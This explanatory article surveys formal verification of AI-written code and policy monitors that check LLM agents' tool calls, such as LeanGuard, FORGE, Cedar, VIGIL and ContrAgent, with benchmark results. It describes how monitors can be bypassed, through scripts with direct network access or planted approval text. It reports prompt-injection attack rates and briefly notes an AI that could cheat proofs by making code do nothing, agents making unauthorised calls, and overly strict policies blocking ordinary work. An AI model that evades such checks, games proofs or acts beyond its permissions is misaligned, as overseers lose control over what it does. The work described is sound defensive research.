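*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that uses fuzz harnesses, small programs that feed random bytes to a library to try to crash it. Many open-source projects already have them. The pipeline compiles the library and one harness into a single program for RISC-V processors, along with sanitizers, which are runtime checks that turn an invalid memory access into a crash. Software then generates the theorem that this program never crashes, without a person or model writing any part of the statement. Claude writes the proof, typically about 600,000 lines of Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it, so nobody has to read the proof.

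Claude completed such proofs for 239 harnesses. Each proof shows that the program ends normally for every input smaller than 64 MB, without a memory error or a failed assertion. Some harnesses also compress data, decompress it and compare the result with the original, and their proofs cover that comparison.

The attempt to prove the theorem also uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to try. Claude then patched the library and proved the theorem for the patched version. Claude could have cheated by making the program do nothing, so that it couldn't crash. The pipeline discouraged this by penalizing patches, giving extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logging every patch for audit.

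Such a result would have been infeasible a few years ago. Verifying the operating system kernel seL4, a landmark of the field, took about twenty person-years. Anthropic's project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The proofs assume that the formal models of the processor and of Linux match the real ones, and that Rocq's kernel, the compiler that builds it and the computer that runs it are all correct. The models cover only a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory and no libraries loaded at run time. These assumptions give people much less to review than 600,000 lines of proof, but they can be wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which used AI agents to verify a small teaching operating system, found 11 bugs in that system and one in the standard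 formal model of RISC-V.

A bigger limit is that the theorem is narrow. As EconoTimes notes, the guarantee doesn't extend to the rest of each library. Lim and colleagues construct an example with a library that reads data in pieces. Its harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it, and a proof would succeed. But the library limits each read to the total size of the data instead of the amount remaining. A program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream therefore reads 16 bytes past the end. This is a legal use of the library, and it could leak whatever is next in memory.

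Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that turn the input bytes into any legal sequence of library calls, with rules in temporal logic to exclude illegal sequences, such as one that reads from a closed stream. A proof about such a harness would cover every program that uses the library correctly. These proofs are harder because they must handle call sequences of any length. The harnesses have been released for 29 libraries as open challenges.

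A proof that code never crashes does not establish that it gives the right answer. The same tools can be used to try to prove that too, if someone has written down what the right answer is. The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows the published standard for its format. Few of the scripts an agent writes will have such a standard.

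Most servers don't run RISC-V programs, and a proof about one compiled program doesn't carry over to another. Researchers are quickly moving beyond RISC-V, however. Eight days after Anthropic's post, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors. Ebner (2026) went further in *SafeJIT*, where AI agents guided by one researcher wrote a small JavaScript engine in four weeks and proved that its RISC-V and x86 versions never crash on any input. The engine has about 6,500 lines of C, and its proof has 485,000 lines of Lean.

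Proofs about the compiled program also avoid the easy mistake of verifying a translation of the source code instead of the code itself. If a model rewrites the agent's TypeScript script in Lean and proves the Lean version correct, the proof applies only to the Lean version. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which models described real systems in a formal language. The descriptions scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the actual code. One description kept every vote that a server had received, while the real program overwrites old votes with new ones. An easy safeguard is to run both versions on the same generated inputs and compare the results, which catches some of these errors but doesn't prove that none remain.

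### Assertions while the program runs

A runtime assertion is a condition that a program checks as it runs. If the condition is false, the program stops or raises an error. A developer can often turn a contract into assertions with little effort, by checking the precondition when a function starts and the postcondition just before it returns.

Assertions are weaker than a proof in one respect, since they cover only the inputs that occur. But they check the real program on a real machine, including the compiler and the hardware, which a proof usually has to assume are correct. *Keel* (2026) describes a program that checks proofs inside the Linux kernel and has itself been proved sound. Its developers still ran it with sanitizers on about 64 million deliberately damaged inputs, to test whether the compiled C behaves as their formal model of C predicts. They found no crashes or memory errors.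 The same inputs exposed five numbered bugs in a competing checker.

Assertions are most useful where proved code meets unproved code. Suppose the verifier has proved that the shop's script returns the correct total if each payment appears only once in the input list. The list comes from a database query that nobody has verified. If the query returns a 45-euro payment twice, the precondition is false, so the theorem does not apply and the script may report 90 euros. An assertion at the start of the script can check for repeated payment numbers and stop the run before it returns a total.

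Runtime checks can also be used when a proof fails. If the verifier runs out of time on the agent's script, the shop can still use the script and keep the postcondition as an assertion. For the maximum method, the assertion goes through the list once more to confirm that the result is in it and that no element is larger. Checking an answer often takes less computation than finding it. To check a sorted list, for instance, a program only has to confirm that the list is in order and has the same elements as the original.

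Some contracts can't be checked this way. A postcondition about every possible integer can't be evaluated case by case, and an assertion after a loop never runs if the loop doesn't end, so the shop also needs a time limit. An assertion about a refund has to come before the payment, because a later check can only detect the loss.

Assertions also don't fix a bad contract. If the postcondition is "result ≥ 0", an assertion will accept 0 as the result for [5, 3, 7], just as the verifier did. A check that uses a different source is more likely to catch the error. For example, the shop could compare the script's total with the total on the payment provider's statement, which doesn't depend on the model's interpretation of the task.

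A proof and an assertion can also address the same condition. In Anthropic's project, the sanitizers are runtime checks, and the theorem is that none of them fires on the inputs it covers. Without the sanitizers, a read past the end of a list might return a stray value and go unnoticed. The sanitizers make the program crash instead, and the theorem rules out that crash.

### Proving the check and then running it

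VeriGuard (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) applies proof to the monitor instead of the agent. Before the agent starts, the system clarifies with the user what the agent may do and has a model write a policy function with a contract. The system tests the function and uses a verifier to check it against the contract, and the model revises the function until it passes. While the agent runs, the function checks each proposed action before it takes effect.

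For the shop, the function might take the amount, the price paid, the days since delivery and whether the customer has confirmed, and return "allow" or "refuse". Its contract requires that it return "allow" only if the amount is at most the price, the days are at most 30 and the confirmation is true. A verifier can easily handle these few lines of arithmetic, and the proof covers every combination of values. The shop needs to prove the function correct only once, however many refunds the agent later proposes.

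This division of labour suits a generative component because it doesn't depend on proving what the language model will propose next, about which nobody can prove much. But the proof covers only the function, not the values it receives. If the software that reads the chat records "yes, but wasn't it 45?" as a confirmation of 40 euros, the verified function will allow the refund. The contract also needs the same scrutiny as any other, because translating the shop's written policy into logic can introduce the same errors as any translation of prose into logic.

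## How are an agent's actions checked before they take effect?

A monitor between the agent and its tools can hold each tool call until the call passes a policy check. Dantas and colleagues rate runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, although its guarantees so far cover only single steps or short stretches of a run.

### The monitor at the tool boundary

A refund passes through the monitor in four steps:

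1. The model proposes a call, such as a refund of 40 euros on order 5127. At this point the call is only structured text.
2. Trusted code intercepts the call and gathers the facts that the policy needs, such as who is logged in, what the customer paid, when the order arrived and what happened earlier in the run.
3. The policy, a program with no language model in it, decides on the basis of the call and these facts.
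4. If the decision is "allow", the software runs the refund and records it. Otherwise the refund never runs, and the agent receives a refusal.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes the check on a tool call as a function of three inputs: the call, the agent's identity and limits, and the policy. The function returns "allow", "deny" or "escalate", along with a signed log entry. The same inputs must always produce the same decision, so the function can't use a language model.

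Either VeriGuard's verified function or a small state machine generated from temporal logic could decide whether to allow a refund. But a proof about the function is of little use if the agent can issue refunds without calling the function, or can itself supply the facts the function relies on.

### What the guarantee depends on

Every consequential call has to pass through the monitor. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, call this condition complete mediation. Their system, FORGE, attaches to the functions through which agent software calls tools and to common libraries for web requests. It cannot control a program that opens its own network connection. If one of the agent's scripts runs on a machine that can reach the shop's payment service, the script can pay a customer without making a refund call that the monitor could intercept.

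The monitor must take its facts from the system's records, not from the model's claims, a condition that Palumbo and colleagues call faithful observation. An agent may wrongly write that a customer has approved a refund because it misread the chat, or because someone planted that sentence in an email it read. In either case, the monitor looks for the approval in a record that the agent can't write to. It treats the agent as a component that might propose anything, so it doesn't have to tell an attack from a mistake.

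The agent also must not be able to alter the monitor. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that runs outside the agent's machine and holds the policy, the users' keys and the secrets that tools need. Because of this separation, even an agent under an attacker's control can't forge an approval or rewrite its own rules. The separation also supports complete mediation, since an agent without a payment service's password can't call that service directly.

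The monitor also needs a default for its own failures. In *Before the Tool Call*, a missing policy or an expired identity leads to a refusal, which engineers call failing closed. The drawback is that a fault in the monitor can stop every refund in the shop.

### How LeanGuard decides

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built LeanGuard, a monitor whose decision procedure they proved correct in Lean. Its policies contain three kinds of rules. A permit allows a class of calls in principle, and LeanGuard denies any call that no permit covers. A requirement adds a condition that a call must meet. A forbid blocks a call even if a permit covers it.

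Let c stand for the proposed call together with the trusted facts and the history. With p, r and f for the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to the call, LeanGuard's decision is

D(c) = allow ⇔ (p₁(c) ∨ p₂(c) ∨ …) ∧ (r₁(c) ∧ r₂(c) ∧ …) ∧ (¬f₁(c) ∧ ¬f₂(c) ∧ …) ∧ ErrorFree(c).

ErrorFree(c) means that every relevant rule ran without an error. Suppose the shop has a permit rule that allows a refund for a logged-in customer if the amount is at most the price paid, delivery was at most 30 days ago, the customer has confirmed, and the order has no earlier refund. A forbid rule blocks refunds for orders under investigation for fraud.

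| Proposed refund of 40 euros on day 12 | Result of the rules | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| confirmed, first refund | permit and requirements true, forbid false | allow |
| not confirmed | one requirement false | deny |
| confirmed, but the order is under investigation | forbid true | deny |
| confirmed, but the record of earlier refunds is unreadable | error | deny |

The last row shows why the formula needs ErrorFree. "No earlier refund" is the negation of "an earlier refund exists", so if a program treated the unreadable record as "false", the negation would be true and would allow a second refund. LeanGuard keeps errors separate from false statements, so missing evidence can never authorise a call.

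Rules about the past use the operators "previous", "once" and "since". LeanGuard can limit each operator to a time window and to events that concern the same customer, conversation or resource. For example, the shop could require the agent to have looked up this order within the last ten minutes, and looking up another customer's order wouldn't count.

LeanGuard ties each confirmation to an exact call and its arguments, and lets the agent use that confirmation only once. It also records each call before the tool runs, so if the payment service times out during a refund and nobody knows whether the money was sent, the order already counts as refunded and the agent can't simply try again.

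### What the soundness theorem covers

The theorem states that if LeanGuard allows a call, then the call, facts and history satisfy the formula above. It is useful because "satisfy" is defined independently of LeanGuard. Sankar and colleagues interpret the policy in LeanLTL, an existing Lean library for temporal logic, and prove that their program agrees with that interpretation for every policy and every history. The library's operators refer to later events, so the proof orders the history from newest to oldest, which turns "once" into "eventually". Lean checks the proofs when the shop builds its policy, and individual calls need no new proof.

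The guarantee about real refunds assumes complete mediation and faithful observation, but the theorem establishes neither. It also doesn't show that the Lean policy matches the written one. A language model drafted the policies for the experiments, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

The proof also does not cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent. In the experiments with simulated customers, a separate model call stood in for a confirmation screen, and it sometimes recorded the consent incorrectly. In one case, the approval it produced did not preserve the customer's payment limit.

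### Results in customer service

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. They encoded the parts of the three companies' policies that a tool monitor can enforce in 45 rules and 583 lines of Lean. Five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters each attempted the same 278 tasks once without LeanGuard, once with LeanGuard issuing refusals without explanation, and once with refusals that named the violated rule and gave a hint.

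| | No monitor | Bare refusal | Refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that ran | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks solved | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs that a language-model judge flagged | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

LeanGuard's zeros follow from the experiment's design, because the experiment counts violations of the same policy that LeanGuard enforces. Two other guards, ToolSafe and Progent, did not significantly change the share of runs with a forbidden call, but neither enforced the Lean policy.

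The figure of 33 calls is an undercount because it comes from a replay of the unguarded runs, and a replay can't check whether the customer consented. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls in the guarded runs, and 338 of these would have changed something without the customer's confirmation. Many of the others would probably have done no harm. In more than 500 cases, for example, the agent tried to use a tool it didn't have, usually one on the customer's own phone.

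The drop in solved tasks was statistically significant with a bare refusal (p = 0.007) but not with feedback (p = 0.21). With feedback, success fell from 73.9% to 66.0% in retail but rose by about 2.5 points in each of the other two domains. In four runs of the official test tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model's retail success fell from 86.9% to 75.0%. A retail rule that lets the agent modify each order only once may have contributed, since it is stricter than the benchmark's own policy. The agents broke that rule in 158 of the stopped calls.

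The judge still flagged some runs, although LeanGuard had approved every call in them. The judge was wrong about some of these runs. For instance, it objected to 18 roaming activations even though the system's records showed that the customer's line was abroad. In other runs, it found real gaps in the Lean policy, such as the lack of a rule against handing a customer to a human colleague too early.

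### What happened after a refusal

Feedback helped agents correct themselves. With feedback, they later met the missing requirement and carried out 48 of the denied actions (9.1%), compared with 34 (5.5%) after bare refusals. Most denied actions stayed blocked, which is often the right outcome. The number of blocked calls also fell from 983 to 719, partly because agents repeated the same call less often.

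Lean can also search for a correction without the model. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the search can return 40 with a proof that this amount would be allowed. A separate condition defines which edits preserve the user's intent, since a smaller purchase doesn't help a user who needs the full amount.

Sankar and colleagues ran this search on recordings of the 1,613 calls that the policy had denied. Only 252 of these had failed because of their arguments. Most of the others needed a different tool, an earlier step, the customer's approval or no call at all. The search proved a repair for 88 of the 252, in a median of 2 milliseconds, and 64 of those repairs redirected a refund to the original payment method.

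The agents never received these repairs, so the repairs' effect on task success is unknown. In 22 cases the agent later made the repaired call on its own, and it solved the task in 16 of them, compared with only 7 of the other 66. This suggests the repairs are useful, though an agent that finds the right call is probably better at the rest of the task too.

### Results under attack

DTap is a benchmark of attacks on agents. The hostile instruction is either in the user's message (a direct attack) or in material that a tool returns (an indirect attack). Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard in seven of DTap's domains, including finance, medicine and travel. The agent was authorized to read the customer's own records and public data but not to change anything.

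| | No monitor | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate tasks solved | 53.1% | 12.5% |

Much of this protection comes from blocking all changes. In travel, finance and law, no direct attack succeeded with LeanGuard, but the agents also solved no legitimate tasks. About half of the legitimate tasks lost to LeanGuard were medical tasks in which it blocked the patient's registration. Excluding the medical domain, LeanGuard reduced success on legitimate tasks from 60.2% to 24.3%.

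Telecom is a fairer test of read-only work, because its legitimate tasks rarely require changes. Success on these tasks was 75.1% without LeanGuard and 75.3% with it, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The shop's agent has a harder task, since it must issue proper refunds and refuse improper ones through the same tool. The DTap experiment doesn't measure how well LeanGuard would allow the proper refunds and block the improper ones.

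LeanGuard also can't stop harm caused by the text of the agent's reply. It allowed no call that changed anything in the 289 attacks that still succeeded. Instead, the agent did things like give a wrong bill amount or ask for card details under a false pretext. Attacks that depend only on the reply's text succeeded 30.2% of the time with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it. The shop would need a separate check on the text.

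### Rules about single requests

Not every monitor needs LeanGuard's access to the history. Cedar, a policy language that Amazon Web Services released as open source, decides one request at a time. A request names who is acting, the action, the resource and some context. The shop could write:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal && context.amount <= resource.paid };
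```

Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` matches and no `forbid` does. The language is restricted enough that a solver can decide whether two policies allow exactly the same requests. If they don't, the solver returns a request that one allows and the other denies.

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to guide a language model that writes policies. The model first breaks the written requirements into small pieces, which a person or another model reviews. The solver then compares each draft policy with limits that the software computes from the approved pieces. On 200 cases, this method produced 178 policies equivalent to a reference policy, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policies directly.

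However, the solver can't detect a wrong choice of vocabulary. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a music app in which band members may download their band's album. If the app records only that a user has the role "band member", members of any band can download it, and no later check reveals the mistake. A refund policy that checks only for the role "customer" would have the same fault.

Cedar also stores no information between requests, so a rule such as "the customer has confirmed" works only if other software records the confirmation and passes it to Cedar as context.

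Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had a model translate an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar, then replayed recorded runs against the Cedar version. Depending on the set-up, it blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs that tried to change a record, including runs on ordinary tasks. With the benchmark's default tools, for instance, it blocked all 89 ordinary runs that attempted a change.

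A policy that blocks all such work isn't necessarily good. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation. The benchmark has no safety policy of its own, so its tasks probably don't provide for either step. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy Cedar enforces, not whether an agent can still do its job while following it. They warn that developers tend to switch off overly strict protections.

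### Rules with triggers and responses

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a language in which each rule has a triggering event, conditions and a response. A rule for large refunds could look like this:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger Refund
check amount_above(100)
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent proposes a refund of more than 100 euros, the software pauses and asks a person. Software can also respond by stopping the agent, running a predefined action or having the model reconsider its plan. These responses can be triggered by a tool call, by a change in the surroundings, such as when a self-driving car detects rain, or by the end of the task.

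AgentSpec prevented unsafe actions in over 90% of risky programming cases, all hazardous actions in ten categories of household tasks, and every traffic violation in the driving scenarios tested. Rules written by OpenAI's 2024 model o1 were less complete. In household tasks, they identified only 70.96% of the hazards, though 95.56% of the actions they flagged were hazardous. In driving, they prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

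### Rules about where data came from

Suppose the agent reads an email from a stranger, looks up a customer's address and then sends a message outside the shop. Each step can be legitimate, but together they may leak the address. FORGE addresses such cases by recording which earlier events could have influenced each call. Its policies are in Datalog, a logic language for databases, in which `:-` means "if":

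```
Tainted(e) :- FromStranger(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- SendsOutside(a), Tainted(a), Private(a).
```

The second line applies repeatedly, so it follows the stranger's influence through any number of steps. Similar rules define `Private`. The record of events is a graph rather than a list because several agents may work at the same time, and an event in one agent's work need not affect another's.

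In one test, five agents worked together on questions about drug side effects and needed a supervisor's approval to consult a government database. They made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions.

Palumbo and colleagues' experiment on AgentDojo shows that the choice of policy matters a great deal. They tested two policies with the same monitor and the same model, GPT-4o. The information-flow policy blocks any consequential call once the agent's context contains untrusted material. The provenance policy checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from. All the agents compared also received the user's request again after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

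| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| No further defence | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Tools limited to a list a model selects for each request | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The two FORGE policies gave nearly the same protection, but one left the agent almost twice as useful as the other. The simple list of tools let through more attacks than either policy but left the agent more useful, so FORGE isn't clearly the better choice for every deployment.

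On τ²-bench, FORGE increased the share of successful attempts from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on shop tasks. The gains were largest on airline tasks where it had blocked an action, which suggests that agents used the refusals to find a correct way to complete the task. Palumbo and colleagues tested much larger models than Sankar and colleagues did, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and such models may be better at acting on a refusal. Model size can't fully explain the difference in results, because the largest model tested with LeanGuard solved fewer tasks with feedback than without a monitor. The two teams also used different policies.

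### Rules about the whole run

VIGIL, a system by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), checks rules that link events anywhere in a run. A rule can require one event before another, require a response after an event, or forbid something until a problem is resolved. It can also require that two events concern the same value. For the shop, "the agent must look up the order that it refunds" becomes

prec( refund with order = x, look-up with order = x ).

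The rule prec(A, B) allows A only after B. For example, a rule may require the agent to look up an order before refunding it. If the agent looks up order 5127 and refunds order 5172, it breaks this rule, even though each call may be valid individually. VIGIL uses an SMT solver to check whether the recorded events are compatible with the rule. If they aren't, the solver identifies the event responsible, and the monitor can block that call. If a rule requires a later response, the monitor gives a verdict only when the run ends.

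Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs of agents using skills, which are packages of instructions and tools. They had labelled 72 of the runs as violating the skills' written rules.

| | Violations caught (of 72) | False alarms (of 80 harmless runs) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language-model judge (Claude Opus 4.6) | 48 | 5 |
| Progent (permissions for each tool) | 40 | 47 |
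| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

This test was built around violations that span several steps, where VIGIL should do well. On AgentDojo, where one call is usually enough to identify a violation, VIGIL caught 298 violations and AgentSpec caught 290. A team whose rules all concern single calls would therefore gain little from checking the whole run.

VIGIL's remaining errors came mainly from steps missing from the trace and from mistranslated rules. In one run, a script created an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between. Neither step appeared in the trace because both happened inside the script, so VIGIL missed the violation. In another run, a rule restricted bulk calendar changes, but the language model that translates the written rules left out the word "bulk". VIGIL therefore raised an alarm when the agent moved a single appointment. The solver's reasoning was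 correct in both cases.

Li and colleagues also applied VIGIL to 216 runs with skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. It raised 44 alarms, 34 of which the researchers confirmed as violations. In one run, a skill required the agent to stop if a command-line program was out of date. The version check failed, but the agent still issued the program's commands. The researchers had replaced the outside programs with stand-ins that only kept a log, so the experiment tested detection rather than the effects of blocking a live agent.

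### Requiring the next step

FORGE can require an approval before a refund, but it can't require a receipt afterwards. ContrAgent, by Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), can do both. Its rules are written in temporal logic, and one might require the agent's next action after a refund to be issuing a receipt. ContrAgent then tells the agent to issue the receipt and rejects any other call. Like Schneider's monitors, it can't force the agent to act, so if the agent stops, ContrAgent can only report the missing receipt.

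Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model. In SOPBench, agents have to follow operating procedures in seven customer-service domains. Some tasks are permitted, and the agent should refuse the others.

| | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
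| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Prompting made the agent refuse too often, especially when a procedure had many conditions. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompting blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The benchmark's procedures suit a formal monitor unusually well because they are already written as explicit conditions and numerical limits. Most organizations would first have to translate a written policy into that form.

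### How much time the checks add

The time for a decision ranges from less than a millisecond to several seconds, mainly depending on whether a language model is involved.

| System | Added time | Where measured |
|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent | 0.16 milliseconds per call | recorded AgentDojo runs |
| FORGE | 0.72 milliseconds per decision (median) | τ²-bench airline tasks, 32 agents at once |
| AgentSpec | milliseconds | programming, household and driving tasks |
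| VIGIL | 4.38 seconds per run | 152 recorded runs |

These figures come from different computers and workloads, so small differences mean little. VIGIL's solver takes only 0.27 seconds. Nearly all of VIGIL's remaining time is spent on a single call to the language model that translates the written rules, and a developer could store that translation for reuse. Mondl and colleagues chose Cedar partly for its speed, but they measured coverage, not time.

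An agent's total running time can grow by much more than these decision times. On AgentDojo, FORGE's provenance policy raised the average from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds per run, and the information-flow policy raised it to 10.18. In the drug-safety test, the average rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, mostly because agents that FORGE refused got the supervisor's approval and then tried again.

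## What should happen when a check fails?

When a check fails, the system should first keep the output or action from taking effect. The best next step depends on how often the check is wrong and whether the system has a simpler way to finish the task. Suppose a customer paid 45 euros for an order and the shop's agent proposes a 60-euro refund. The shop's software can respond in six ways.

| Response | In the refund example |
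|---|---|
| Stop | The refund never runs, and the agent's run ends. |
| Ask a person | An employee looks at the proposed refund and decides. |
| Return the reason and retry | The agent receives a message that 45 euros is the limit and proposes another call. |
| Repair | Software lowers the amount to 45 euros. |
| Substitute | Software makes the agent generate a permitted call instead, such as looking up the payment. |
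| Switch | A fixed refund form with no language model in it takes over. |

### Stopping or asking a person

Stopping the run is the easiest response to build, but it can do harm. If a customer writes on day 30 and the software stops, she may miss the deadline when she tries again the next day. Stopping can also leave work half done, for example when the agent has refunded an order but not yet recorded the refund in the accounts.

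Asking a person to review the output keeps the case moving, but false alarms can make the review worthless. Suppose a check passes 95% of right outputs and 5% of wrong ones, and 1% of proposed refunds are wrong. Out of 1,000 refunds, the check holds back about 59, of which about 50 are correct. An employee who sees that most held refunds are correct may start approving them without reading. The software also needs a default for when nobody answers, and for a payment the safer default is to refuse it.

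### Returning the reason

A refusal that names the violated rule gives the agent information it can use, though Sankar and colleagues found only a small gain with LeanGuard. Feedback helped more in *Outcome Monitors* (2026), which studied tools that fail without reporting an error. When a detector added a warning to the tool's result, agents completed 28.1% of 320 tasks, up from 10.9%. The warning listed substitute tools, and agents switched to one in 48.6% of cases and retried the failed tool in 14.0%. The study covered tool faults, so its results may not apply to actions that a policy forbids.

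*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), which covers 13 open models, found that the same error message led to different behaviour depending on where it appeared and whether the failed exchange stayed in the conversation. Keeping the failed exchange and adding a new user turn prevented a Llama model from giving up, but no arrangement was best for every model.

The reason given for a failed check can also reveal too much. If the shop blocks a refund because of a fraud investigation, the agent may repeat that reason to the suspect. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) deals with a similar problem in price negotiations by leaving the buyer's price limit out of the feedback to the seller's agent. The agent can revise a rejected draft once, and after a second rejection it takes no action that round. Even with this limit, 42 of 50 negotiations included a successful revision and ended in a valid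 agreement.

### Repairing the output

Software can also correct the call, as LeanGuard's search did for some recorded calls. But a corrected call may satisfy the rule and still be wrong. Lowering the refund from 60 euros to 45 satisfies the rule, but the right amount may be 20 euros for one damaged item, and the customer hasn't confirmed either amount. The shop should therefore treat a corrected call as a new proposal that needs its own check and confirmation.

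Repairing text is harder because no rule defines what a repaired reply must still contain. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), automatic repair of replies reduced their usefulness by 22.3%, while guardrails on tool calls had no measurable effect on task completion.

### Switching to a simpler component

Control engineers have long used a simple, trusted component to back up a complex one. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complex to verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The system runs the fast program first and lets it reorder the items but not add, change or delete any. A verified routine then checks that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does,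 and would be even if a person did the first sort instead.

A flight computer often can't tell whether a steering command is correct. The Simplex architecture avoids this problem by asking whether a simple backup controller could still keep the aircraft safe after the command. Let R be the set of states from which the backup is guaranteed to preserve safety. At each step, a decision module predicts the state that the complex controller's command would lead to:

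- If that state is in R, the module executes the command.
- If it isn't, the module discards the command and the backup takes over.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) calls a command of the second kind "unrecoverable". If the system starts in R, the complex controller cannot take it out of R, so the backup always gets control in time. The module can return control to the complex controller once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

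Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller was new and complex, while its backup used Boeing 747 control laws that had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within states that the backup can handle. Sha also requires that faults in the complex component can't corrupt the backup and that the backup always runs on time.

The backup doesn't always need a proof in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks at runtime. In one of its case studies, neural networks control groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally issue unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevents collisions.

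### Shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies a related idea to systems that learn by trial and error. A program called a shield can give the learner a list of safe actions before each choice, much as constrained decoding limits a model to permitted tokens. Alternatively, the shield can replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it.

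A shield has to act before a violation becomes unavoidable. A car heading for a cliff, for example, must brake while it still has room to stop. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore treat safety as a game in which the environment moves first and the system responds. They compute the largest set W of safe states from which the system can always respond with an action that keeps it in W, whatever move the environment makes. The shield forbids only the actions that leave W, so it interferes as little as possible.

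Computing W requires a model of the environment. The model can be coarse, but it must include everything the environment might really do.

### Why a conversation is harder to make safe than a vehicle

Engineers still favour Simplex for vehicles and robots. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses it as the basis for runtime protection of physical systems that contain large general-purpose models. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) leaves open whether Simplex can work for LLM agents, because they fail through bad reasoning and ignored procedures rather than hardware faults.

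A vehicle has a measurable position and speed, physics limits what can happen next, and slowing to a stop is safe in many situations. A conversation has no comparable state. "A colleague will contact you" looks like a safe reply, but it is false if no colleague is available, and the delay could make the customer lose her refund. To compute W, the shop would also need to list everything a customer might write next, which it can't do.

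Some mistakes in conversation also take effect long before any rule fires. Suppose the agent tells a customer on day 10 that she has 60 days to return her kettle. When she asks for a refund on day 40, the monitor correctly blocks it, but the shop must break either its promise or its rule. The shop's last chance to prevent this was before the agent made the promise, and a check on refund calls doesn't cover what the agent tells customers.

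A Simplex design is realistic for the refund itself, though not for the rest of the conversation. Like a vehicle's state, an order's state can be described by a few values, which are stored in a database, and a fixed form can take over from the agent at any point until the money leaves the shop's account.

### The verifier tax

Blocking a bad action helps the customer only if the agent then finds a good one. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured how often this happens. They ran 2,970 conversations on τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark used to test LeanGuard. It has 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks, and they ran each task three times with two open models and three designs:

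- The model calls tools directly.
- A planner chooses each step, and a verifier reviews each proposed action.
- The verifier also receives the written policy rules.

The agent, the planner and the verifier were the same model with different prompts. The agent could revise a rejected action, but after three rejections in one turn, the software carried out the last proposal anyway.

The main measure was the safe success rate, where success means that the final database was correct. The table shows this rate, with the rate of all successes in brackets.

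| | No verifier | Verifier without policy | Verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% (22.7%) | 0.7% (25.3%) | 0.0% (23.3%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% (21.2%) | 0.0% (20.0%) | 0.6% (21.5%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% (28.7%) | 5.3% (26.0%) | 4.7% (25.3%) |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% (4.9%) | 4.4% (5.5%) | 2.9% (5.5%) |

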